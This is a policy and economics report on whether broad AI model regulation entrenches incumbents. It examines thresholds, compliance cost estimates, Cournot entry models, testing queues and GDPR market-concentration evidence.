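# Whether regulating all AI models, not only frontier systems, entrenches incumbents and slows open-model competitors

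## The dispute and the kinds of rule it concerns

Some artificial intelligence laws apply to nearly every AI model, while others apply only to the handful of companies that build the most capable ones. Critics of the broad laws argue that startups, and developers who publish their models for anyone to download, cannot afford to comply, so the laws protect the large companies that can. Defenders of regulation answer that lawmakers can avoid this by exempting everyone below a threshold.

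The dispute came up throughout California's debate over SB 1047, a bill on frontier models (the most capable models of their time) that the governor vetoed in 2024. It resurfaced in July 2026, when a downloadable Chinese model, Kimi K3, came close to the best American systems and policymakers in Washington discussed restricting such models.

### Open models, closed models and incumbents

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights", until the model performs well. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access through an app or a programming interface. Open-weight models have published weights that anyone can download, run and modify.

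Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what a developer gives up: the ability to monitor for misuse, control who uses the model, repair safeguards as weaknesses appear, and withdraw the model. In return, users can run the model privately and adapt it, and no supplier can change or retire their copy.

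Open source requires more than open weights. For *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none supplied the account of training data that the definition requires. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, rejects the open–closed binary because a developer can open or close the data, code, weights and several other components separately. The weights matter most for competition because they let another company run the model and sell it.

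Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026. It estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5, a closed model that OpenAI released in August 2025, but marks that figure as speculative.

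An incumbent is an established developer with large revenue and a strong market position. Anthropic is a clear case. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) put its annualised revenue above $65 billion in August. Incumbents can also publish open weights, as Amazon did in December 2026, and Nobel and colleagues warn that technology giants can use openness to entrench their power. Entrenchment here means a lasting gain in an incumbent's position because something keeps rivals out or holds them back. This excludes gains from offering a better model and gains that last only a few months while rivals hire lawyers.

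### Five ways to scope a rule

The broadest option is to cover all models, whatever their size or maker, but calls to regulate "all" models can be narrower than this. According to ChinaTechNews's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in July for mandatory safety testing of all models before release, both open and closed. That wording leaves unclear whether small models are included. A law could require testing for every frontier model, downloadable or not, while exempting the thousands of small ones.

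A compute threshold covers models whose training took more than a stated number of operations. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and a later amendment added a condition that the training compute cost at least $100 million. Compute is a stand-in for capability, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think it is becoming a poor one. Their main example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics because it spent longer on each answer, and which almost certainly fell below the SB 1047 threshold. Similarly, Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's capability index and GPT-5 scores 150, although Epoch estimates that Kimi took about an eleventh of the compute. A fixed threshold also covers a growing number of ordinary models as computing gets cheaper.

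Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than individual models. Such a rule covers a developer once its revenue or spending passes a threshold, such as a set amount spent on AI research and computing in a given year, and then applies to its activities as a whole. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. A startup below the threshold would not be covered just because it trained one unusually efficient model, but a low-spending developer of a dangerous model would also be exempt.

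Lawmakers could instead write a capability test, so that duties begin when a model can perform a specified task, such as carrying out a cyberattack unaided. This kind of rule targets the danger most directly. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts still dispute which properties are dangerous, and that much of the value of frontier regulation lies in gathering evidence before those properties appear. A capability test also poses a competitive problem, because developers may have to pay for testing just to learn that they are exempt.

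Regulation of uses attaches duties to what people do with a model, such as screening job applicants, and puts the burden first on the business that deploys it. Ball and Ramakrishnan nevertheless think use-based laws are often much more onerous than model-based ones, citing the European Union's AI Act and several American state bills. They expect compliance costs to deter customers from adopting AI at all, which would reduce developers' sales however small their models are.

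A rule's scope determines who must comply, which is separate from how burdensome compliance is. A legislature could require every developer, including a student with one graphics card, to file a one-page notice. It could also forbid only four companies from releasing anything without a permit. The notice requirement is an all-model rule, but almost no one would expect it to drive developers out of the market.

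### The two arguments

The critics' case, which may be named the entrenchment argument, runs as follows.

1. A rule that covers every model creates fixed compliance costs: testing, documentation and legal advice that cost a small developer about as much as a large one.
2. Small developers and developers of open-weight models cannot bear those costs.
3. They therefore leave the market, never enter it, or hold back models that they would have released.
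4. With fewer rivals, incumbents keep customers and prices that competition would have taken from them.
5. So all-model rules entrench incumbents.

The reply may be named the exemption argument.

1. A frontier-only rule places duties only on developers or models above a threshold.
2. Small developers, including those who publish open weights, fall below it.
3. A rule that places no duties on a developer does that developer no harm.
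4. So frontier-only rules do not cause the harm that critics describe.

These arguments concern different kinds of rule, so a person could accept both and conclude that thresholds are a good idea. The disagreement is about particular premises.

Whether unequal compliance costs become unbearable for small developers depends on how large the costs are and how small the developers are. Z.ai, a Beijing developer of leading open-weight models, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If a rule cost every developer $1 million a year, it would take about 1 percent of Z.ai's revenue and less than 0.002 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue. The burden would be some six hundred times heavier for Z.ai in proportion to revenue, but neither company would close because of it. The same rule would take half the revenue of a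 startup with sales of $2 million.

The entrenchment argument also groups together two kinds of developer with different problems. Small developers lack money, while developers of open-weight models, even well-funded ones, may be unable to perform duties that require control over the model, such as monitoring its users.

The weak points in the exemption argument are its claims that open developers fall below the threshold and that a developer without duties suffers no harm. Many companies build products on models that others have trained, so a rule that applies only to the supplier can still hurt a startup if the supplier withdraws or delays the model. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 startups, described an extreme case when he told Bloomberg Television in July 2026 that a ban on open models would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies"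 that use them.

### Fewer developers, higher profits, slower releases

People who say that regulation "helps the incumbents" may have in mind any of three outcomes, and each can occur without the others.

Incumbents can gain little even when the number of developers falls, because any company with servers can offer a model to customers once its weights are public. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) describes how competition among these hosts pushes prices toward the cost of computing. Ten companies hosting one very good open model may hold down an incumbent's prices more than ten struggling developers would.

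Regulation can also change incumbents' profits without changing the number of competitors. A costly frontier-only rule lowers the profits of the companies it covers even if no new rival appears, and a rule that makes business customers nervous about unfamiliar suppliers could raise incumbents' profits without driving any supplier out of the market.

Finally, regulation can slow open releases even if every developer stays in business. Moonshot already sells access to its models before it publishes their weights. It offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own interface on 23 October 2026 and released the weights twelve days later, on 4 November. A testing requirement could stretch that delay to months, or lead the company to keep its next model closed. When the best open-weight model trails the frontier by about three months, a three-month delay for open models alone would double the gap. If the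 delay applied to closed models too, the gap would stay roughly the same, and everybody would get new models later.

### The market in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead with closed models. Chinese companies supply most of the strongest open-weight ones: Moonshot's Kimi, DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai's GLM. The Manhattan Institute calls Chinese labs the global default for open weights. It attributes their success chiefly to price, but also to American open releases being too irregular for developers to plan around. Among Western companies, Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models, France's Mistral releases open-weight models, and OpenAI and Google have each released some alongside their closed ones. On 1 December Amazon (2026) released Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model so far.

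Open models are widely used. In Mozilla's 2026 developer survey, 79 percent of developers used open models, 71 percent used closed ones, and half used both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production, which Mozilla attributes to the tooling around them. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese developers built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's figures leave out customers who buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, so they overstate the open share of the whole market.

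Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend on who measures. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a general index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. Government institutes and Epoch AI, which keeps a running list of its findings in *Open-weight models*, make similar comparisons with their own tests.

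| Measured by | Open-weight model and test | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, general index, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Average of the best open models, general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, several fields, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, cyberattack skills, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
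| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyberattack skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones differ partly because they use different tests. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Amazon found a similar pattern. On DeepSWE, a common coding benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On software tasks that Amazon drew from its own businesses and kept out of training, Opus 5.5 led by 85.3 to 58.6. Amazon was promoting a rival to both models, but the reversal is too large to ignore, and it suggests that three months is at the optimistic end of the range.

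Kimi K3 brought open weights to the centre of the dispute. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (2026) reported that it had 2.8 trillion parameters, making it the world's largest open model. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. It also finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's broader text ranking at 40 percent lower cost. Until then, American officials had taken comfort in estimates that put China six to twelve months behind.

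The headline went too far. AI World noted that Moonshot itself conceded K3 "still trails" Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3's lag was also not the shortest yet. Raschka puts it at 95 days on release, while Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in 2024.

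The work open models could do had changed. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody did anything economically valuable with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025, whereas K3 and GLM-5.3 can handle many of the coding and agentic tasks that produced Anthropic's revenue. An incumbent could now lose sales to a downloadable model. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, increased this competition. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 55, above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 53 and below only Opus 5.5 at 58, and that it was half the price of Opus 5.5.

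Models this strong also make it less safe to assume that open developers fall below a frontier threshold. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. A threshold of $500 million in annual revenue would have exempted the company based on its 2025 sales, although investors valued it at about $65 billion by July. SB 1047's compute threshold would probably have exempted it too, if GLM-5.2's training compute was similar to the 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for the earlier GLM-4.7. A threshold based on a test of cyberattack skills might well have covered it.

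## How compliance costs and waiting times weigh on small developers

The entrenchment argument depends on fixed compliance costs, such as testing and legal advice. Other compliance costs grow with a firm's sales. For example, if a law requires a company to screen every answer its chatbot gives, its screening costs rise with each new user.

A rule that costs every firm a fixed $1 million a year would take 20 percent of the revenue of a startup with $5 million in sales, and about 0.0015 percent of Anthropic's $65 billion. If the rule instead cost every firm 1 percent of its sales, the startup would pay $50,000 and Anthropic $650 million, and neither would gain an advantage.

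Developers of open-weight models often have less revenue per user to cover fixed compliance costs, because other companies can host their models and keep the proceeds. A university group that gives its model away has no sales and pays for compliance out of its grant.

### Fixed costs and the number of firms

Economists often use the Cournot model to work out how many firms a market can support. In this model, identical firms sell the same product, and each decides how much to produce given what the others produce. The price is a − bQ, where Q is total output, a is the price at which nobody buys, and b measures how fast the price falls as output grows. Each firm pays c per unit, plus a fixed cost F to be in the market. For an AI developer, F would include training the model and any fixed compliance cost.

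Sun (2016), in *Oligopoly*, derives the result for b = 1, and the general version takes three steps.

1. With n firms in the market, each sells (a − c) / (b(n + 1)).
2. Each firm therefore earns (a − c)² / (b(n + 1)²) before paying F.
3. New firms keep entering until those earnings only just cover F. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of firms:

n* = (a − c) / √(bF) − 1

Suppose identical firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each paying a fixed cost F plus c per unit, and the market price is a − bQ, where Q is total output. Let (a − c)²/b equal 1,000. When F is 10, the market supports nine firms. If a new law raises F to 40, the market supports four, the margin of price over c doubles, and total output falls by about 11 percent.

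Since n* depends on the square root of F, small increases in fixed cost have little effect on it. A 10 percent rise in F lowers n* from 9 to about 8.5. So the size of a compliance bill matters less than its ratio to what a developer must spend anyway. A $1 million bill is 0.2 percent of the cost of a $500 million training run, but five times the cost of a $200,000 one.

The direction of the effect does not depend on these numbers. In *Comparative statics in Cournot free entry equilibrium*, Corchón and Fradera prove for a much wider class of markets that a higher fixed cost never increases the number of firms or total output.

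Having fewer firms does not always make society worse off, however. Sun shows that free entry in this model attracts too many firms, because each newcomer pays F again and wins many of its customers from existing firms. In the example, four firms with the old fixed cost of 10 would produce a larger total benefit for customers and firms combined than nine would (440 against 405). Under the law, the total is only 320, because each of the four remaining firms spends an extra 30. Customers are worse off with four firms in either case, because they pay more. The model also omits the possibilities that new firms bring different products and that compliance spending improves safety, both of which matter a great deal for AI.

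### When the surviving firms gain

The four surviving firms in the basic example are no better off. Each earns 40 before fixed costs and pays 40 in fixed costs, so its profit is zero, as it was when there were nine firms. Customers are worse off because there are fewer firms and prices are higher, but this is not yet entrenchment, because no firm has a protected position. Incumbents gain only if some further condition holds.

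The number of firms must be a whole number, which already allows some profit. If the law raises F to 30 instead of 40, four firms still survive and each makes a profit of 10. A fifth firm would earn only 27.8 before fixed costs, so it stays out. Corchón and Fradera point out that free entry can coexist with a wide range of profit rates for this reason.

Incumbents gain much more when the law treats them differently from newcomers. Suppose four firms are already selling models when a testing law passes, and the law exempts models already on the market ("grandfathering"). The four firms' fixed cost stays at 10, while a newcomer's would be 40. No newcomer enters, and each incumbent makes 30.

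| Fixed cost | Firms | Earnings per firm before fixed cost | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for everyone | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 40 for everyone | 4 | 40 | 0 |
| 30 for everyone | 4 | 40 | 10 |
| 10 for four existing firms, 40 for newcomers | 4 | 40 | 30 |

Compliance costs that incumbents have already paid favor them in the same way as grandfathering. A company that voluntarily built a safety-testing team has little more to spend when testing becomes compulsory, while a new competitor has to build a team from scratch. Scale can have a similar effect, since a company with ten products can use one compliance department for all of them.

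An incumbent can even profit from a cost that falls on everyone equally, if its rivals expect it to stay in the market whatever happens. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, show this for a wide range of markets and list regulation among the ways a firm could bring about such a cost. With a fixed cost of 80, the same market has room for two firms, each making a profit of about 31. If a regulation raises the fixed cost to 112, two firms can no longer cover it, so one leaves. The other becomes a monopolist and makes about 138, even after paying the higher cost. The incumbent gains only if its rival is the one that leaves. A developer with large cash reserves can wait out a year of losses, but a startup whose investors see those losses coming may not get its next round of funding.

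Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, give the classic account of why a dominant firm might want expensive rules. A firm that tries to drive out competitors by selling below cost loses money first, and usually more than they do, because it sells more. It can avoid that loss by raising competitors' costs instead. Rivals produce less as soon as their costs go up, so the dominant firm can raise its price or market share at once, even if no rival closes. One of their examples is a compulsory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

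In their analysis, a dominant firm faces many small rivals that take the market price as given. Raising those rivals' costs is profitable if the price the dominant firm can charge at its existing level of sales rises by more than its average cost. For example, if a standard adds $4 to rivals' cost of producing each additional unit and raises the market price by $2, the dominant firm gains as long as its own cost per unit rises by less than $2. If customers readily stop buying when prices rise, the price increase will be smaller and the strategy less attractive.

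For AI, the effect on competition depends on the type of duty. A requirement to run every request through an approved monitoring service would raise small providers' costs per request, but might barely affect incumbents with their own monitoring software. A one-off test before release doesn't change the cost of serving each request, so once an open-weight model has passed and is public, the companies hosting it can sell it as cheaply as before. Such a test helps incumbents only if it stops some developers from releasing models.

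None of this shows that an incumbent supports a rule in order to hurt its rivals. A company might gain from a safety standard and also sincerely believe in it.

### Estimates of what AI rules cost

The European Union's AI Act prompted an early dispute over compliance costs. CEPS, a Brussels research institute, estimated the proposal's costs for the European Commission with two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone. The main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who is admitted to a university. Providers of these systems need a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for building and checking their products. According to CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a company starting from scratch would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. At the top of that range, a firm with sales of €5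 million would spend 8 percent of its revenue in the first year and 1.4 percent a year after that.

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, estimated a much higher total of €31 billion over five years. CEPS replied that the think tank had probably taken a 17 percent compliance cost rate from the CEPS study and applied it to all European investment in AI. CEPS had assumed that only 10 percent of AI systems would be high-risk, which would by itself reduce the total to about €3 billion. The 17 percent rate also applied only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements.

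CEPS has the stronger argument about the total cost, but it and the Center for Data Innovation nearly agreed on the cost to a small firm. The Center put it at up to €400,000, and the upper CEPS figures for the first year add up to €401,400. They disagreed about how many firms would have to pay it. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff left quality management systems out of their cost estimate because most companies making AI systems already had them. If so, the estimate omits a cost that falls mainly on companies without established procedures, which probably include many startups.

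The early method also cannot show whether small firms pay proportionally more, because it assumes that they do not. Intellera (2022), a consultancy that modelled the Act's cost for a company with revenue of €23.2 million, observed that the original study calculated compliance costs as a fixed proportion of the AI market's value. That calculation may still give a reasonable total for Europe.

### Compliance costs beside training costs

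High-risk systems are mostly finished products. For the underlying models, the most detailed cost figures come from the *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a group that wanted stricter rules. The analysis estimated the cost of complying with the strictest version then under negotiation, the European Parliament's draft Article 28b, which would have required developers to test their models, involve outside experts, document the results and run a quality management system.

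The Future Society estimated that compliance would cost about €824,000 for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. This covers five extra staff for three months (€362,500), an external evaluation (€101,162), and documentation and quality management (€360,000). The total was only about 1.7 times higher for a model trained with a hundred times as much compute. Compliance came to 1.34 percent of the investment needed to build the model at 10²⁴ FLOP and 0.07 percent at 10²⁶.

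The Future Society called these costs negligible, which seems right for the companies it studied. But its figures also confirm the critics' premise that compliance is close to a fixed cost, since the burden was about nineteen times heavier on the smaller of the two models. Even that model was fairly large, as only six companies had trained anything above 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023.

The percentages also depend on a generous estimate of investment. The Future Society assumed that developers buy their chips instead of renting them, and it added €41.4 million for staff, half of OpenAI's 2022 payroll, whatever the size of the model. A team of fifteen people spends far less, so the table compares compliance costs with hardware and energy costs alone. The first row extends The Future Society's assumption that hardware and energy costs rise in proportion to compute, and includes only the €360,000 in compliance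 costs that it treats as the same for every model.

| Training compute | Hardware and energy | Compliance | Compliance as a share of hardware and energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (extrapolated) | €0.19 million | at least €0.36 million | at least 186% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | €19.3 million | €0.82 million | 4.3% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | €193 million | €0.98 million | 0.5% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | €1,951 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

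These are 2023 prices. Computing has become cheaper since then, so a fixed compliance bill would now be a larger share of the cost of training a model of any given size. Some of The Future Society's assumptions raise its estimate, such as San Francisco salaries and a second external evaluation after a failed first one. But the estimate leaves out the testing team that it assumes each company already has, which a newcomer would have to hire in addition to the five extra staff.

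The leading open-weight developers are in the lower rows of the table. Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would put its compliance bill below 1 percent of hardware and energy costs. A bill that small would not stop Moonshot from training a model. In the Cournot example, a 1.34 percent increase in the fixed cost F lowers the number of firms only from 9 to 8.9. But for a developer whose whole budget is €500,000, the €360,000 for paperwork would raise F by 72 percent. In a market of such developers, the number of firms would fall from nine to six.

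The cost argument is strong for small developers if a law imposes the full set of duties on them, but weak for well-funded makers of large open-weight models. It becomes stronger when the law applies those duties to each model separately. A developer that publishes one model in eight sizes could then face eight evaluations, even though the same team built them all.

### Official figures from Brussels and the United States

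The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed in November to simplify the AI Act, accepts that smaller companies bear a disproportionate compliance burden and estimates that the changes would save €297 million to €433 million. The accompanying *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) explains where the savings come from, and very little of the money relates to developing models.

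Between half and three quarters of the total saving comes from no longer requiring companies to ensure that their staff understand AI. The Commission estimated that 222,750 companies use AI and that the duty costs each of them up to €1,000 a year, or up to €222.75 million altogether. Simpler documentation for mid-sized companies would save only €2.5 million, or €2,000 for each of 1,250 firms. Eunews (2025) nevertheless attributed a saving of €225 million to simpler documentation.

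The Commission's estimate of the cost of late technical standards is more relevant to small developers. Standards tell a company which tests and documents will satisfy the law, and without them every firm has to work this out for itself. The staff document estimates that missing standards would raise compliance and verification costs by 34 percent on average, or €68 million to €204 million a year across the EU. The estimate comes from a survey of companies that had signed up to the Commission's voluntary AI Pact. A fifth of them expected costs to rise by more than 80 percent, and about 40 percent could not give a figure. The average is 34 percent if those who gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase, and about 57 percent if they are left out.

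Public estimates in the United States mostly measure government spending, so they give little indication of developers' costs. For example, the California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53, the 2025 law that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, includes $2.5 million for a state report on a public computing cluster. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expects a separate proposal to create a commission overseeing frontier AI companies to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year. Fees, assessments and penalties would generally cover those costs.

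Fees pass the government's costs on to developers as compliance costs, and the fee formula determines how much each developer pays. Suppose the commission costs $30 million a year. If fifty developers split that equally, each pays $600,000, which is 12 percent of revenue for the startup with $5 million in revenue. If they pay in proportion to revenue and the industry takes in $150 billion, the startup pays $1,000.

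In its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, OpenAI says that New York's RAISE Act, SB 53 and an Illinois bill share common requirements. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision analysis of the blueprint, Khan (2026) considers published frameworks and transparency reports the easiest part to put into practice, because the major labs already publish both. If these laws mainly require documents, The Future Society's figure of €360,000 for documentation and quality management is a rough guide to the cost per model. The mandatory evaluations and annual outside audits that the blueprint would add would cost more. Khan calls them a "tollbooth" for a startup trying to enter the frontier tier, and notes that the blueprint doesn't specify the threshold or who pays.

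### The cost of waiting

Waiting for a required test costs developers money even if the test itself is free. A startup that spends $400,000 a month on salaries and computing loses $800,000 during a two-month wait, about as much as The Future Society's estimate of the total compliance cost for a 10²⁴ FLOP model. An incumbent can keep selling its previous model while the new one is under review, but a startup with one product has nothing to sell, and its model may be out of date by the time it gets an answer.

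How long developers wait depends on how close the testing office is to full capacity. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, submissions arrive at random, reviews vary in length, and one team handles them in order. The average time from submission to decision, in months, is then

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both measured in models per month. An office that can review ten models a month and receives five takes 0.2 months on average, or about six days. With 9.5 arrivals a month the average is two months, and with 9.9 it is ten. If arrivals exceed capacity, the queue never stops growing.

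By the same arithmetic, a little spare capacity shortens waits a lot. When 9.5 models arrive each month, raising monthly capacity from ten reviews to twelve cuts the average wait from two months to about twelve days.

Khan estimates that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models. If each employee cost $500,000, including equipment and secure facilities, that would pay for 200 people. If 150 of them tested models and each review took five people three months, the time The Future Society allowed for an internal evaluation, CAISI could complete ten reviews a month. Khan thinks hiring will be a tighter limit than funding, because CAISI would compete with AI companies for the same scarce experts.

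Ten reviews a month would be enough for a frontier-only rule, unless model updates also needed review. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs. If each submitted one model a month, half of the thirty testing teams would be free at any time and models would rarely queue, although each review would still take three months. But labs update their models frequently, and if each lab submitted two versions a month, arrivals would equal capacity and the queue would grow without limit. A frontier-only rule therefore needs a sensible definition of when an update requires a new test. OpenAI's blueprint calls for such a definition but does not supply one.

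A rule covering all models would overwhelm such an office immediately. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosts well over a million, many of them modified versions of others. If developers submitted just 1,000 models a month, the backlog would reach 11,880 within a year, and a model submitted then would wait 99 years. The government would soon have to replace most expert reviews with automated tests, accept developers' own declarations, or exempt most models.

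With its planned staffing, the EU would also face a long queue if it required approval before AI systems were released. The European Commission wants 50 additional staff to enforce the Act for at least 230 AI systems and up to 100 more embedded in large platforms. If each examination took five people three months, those staff could examine 40 systems a year and would need about eight years for all 330. The Commission plans to supervise these systems, which does not require examining each one before release.

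Critics of licensing are right to worry about queues, but the danger depends on the scope of the rules and on what happens when the reviewing office is late. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, warned of "long queues" under what he called a "DMV for AI" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline, so nobody would have to wait longer than the legal limit. Anthropic's proposal from the same month would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail testing, so a slow office could do much more damage to a developer.

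A deadline limits the harm to competition by weakening the test. Khan observes that the requirement would bind least when CAISI was busiest. She suggests giving CAISI a time-limited extension instead of automatically allowing release. That would preserve more of the safety benefit, but a small developer would have to budget for the full extension.

### Making compliance cheaper for small firms

Supporters of broad rules reply that lawmakers can reduce all these costs, for example by asking less of smaller firms. The AI Act already lets the smallest companies use a simplified quality management system, and the Commission's 2025 proposal would extend this to all small and medium-sized firms. The Commission estimates that about 7,000 more companies would benefit, but it lacks the evidence to estimate how much each would save. The savings could be substantial, because setting up the full system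 accounts for most of the small firm's costs. The €2,000 reduction in documentation costs for mid-sized firms helps but hardly affects whether anyone enters the market.

Shared tools reduce the fixed cost more directly. If a hundred startups use the same €330,000 set of procedures, each one's share is €3,300, plus the cost of adapting them. Intellera saw shared innovation hubs as a way to give small companies the economies of scale that large ones already have. Companies seem to want this kind of help. In the Commission's AI Pact survey, 72 percent said the most useful measure would be a single platform with all the guidance and compliance tools. Shared tools save money only if they arrive before the legal deadline. They work best for procedures and standard tests, and help less when experts must devise new tests for a novel model.

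Governments can also do the testing themselves, at public expense. Khan argues that with so few frontier labs, government testers could be quicker to set up and more independent than a new industry of private auditors paid by the companies they inspect. Small developers would avoid the auditor's fee, although they would still have to prepare the model and answer questions. Public testing is much harder to provide under a rule that covers all models, because there are so many. If the government used private auditors to cope with the volume, small developers would have to pay the fee unless the government subsidised it.

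Subsidies could instead offset compliance costs by lowering other costs. Encode (2025), an advocacy group, supported SB 53 partly because it would develop plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, alongside duties for the largest developers. In the Cournot model, free computing worth $1 million has the same effect on entry as removing $1 million in compliance costs. But the cluster would not lower anyone's costs until it was running, which may be years after the duties take effect.

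Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test products under a regulator's supervision, can give startups early advice and reduce the risk of an expensive mistake, but their capacity is limited. The Commission's plan for an EU-wide AI sandbox allows for three full-time staff. If helping one company took one employee three months, the sandbox could help twelve companies a year. Other companies would face the same queue as before, and the offer of free, useful help would probably make it longer.

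## What earlier regulation did to small firms and market concentration

Most estimates of what AI rules will cost are forecasts, but economists have studied the actual effects of another broad law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR, which took effect on 25 May 2018, restricts how organisations collect, store and share personal data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The law has no minimum size threshold, and Jiménez Hernández, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, estimates that it affects more than 20 million firms. This breadth makes it a rough parallel to a rule covering all AI models.

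### Concentration among website suppliers

Most websites rely on outside suppliers to place advertisements, count visitors or host videos. These suppliers usually receive data about each visitor, so the GDPR gave websites a reason to use fewer of them. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded the suppliers on more than 27,000 popular websites, loading each page as a visitor from France would. They checked once just before the law took effect and thirteen times in the next six months. After one week, the average site had cut its suppliers by 15 percent, from 14.5 to 12.4.

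Small suppliers lost more than large ones. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share, which ranges from almost 0 for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. Across all suppliers, the index rose 17 percent, from 146 to 171, equivalent to going from 68 equal firms to 58. Google and Facebook account for the whole increase, since concentration among the other suppliers fell by 6 percent. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival's, then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time.

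Concentration rose by similar amounts whether or not a website used a tool for cookie notices or consent, so the change came from websites' own choice of supplier, not from visitors. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have favoured large suppliers because those suppliers offered a better product or lower legal risk.

Most of the increase had gone by December 2018:

| Type of supplier | HHI before the GDPR | Change after 1 week | Change after 27 weeks |
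|---|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | 146 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Social media | 4,251 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

The one-week figures are more reliable than the later ones. Johnson and colleagues had no control group, and websites had been adding suppliers for years, including about 6 percent more in the year before the law. A return to the old level doesn't prove the law's effect had worn off. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to their old suppliers when they saw nobody enforcing the rules. A law with strict enforcement from the first day could have a longer-lasting effect.

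Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites for a year before the GDPR and six months after it. They found that concentration rose by 1.7 percent, much less than 17 percent, and did not change significantly when they excluded Google. Google's overall share grew by about 0.3 percentage points from 29.7 percent. It gained 1.4 points in analytics and 0.4 in advertising, where it lost customers but fewer than its rivals did, and it lost 1.1 points in video and audio players. The data came from servers in California, so they show how websites treated American visitors, whom the law often did not cover. This probably explains part of the gap between the two concentration estimates.

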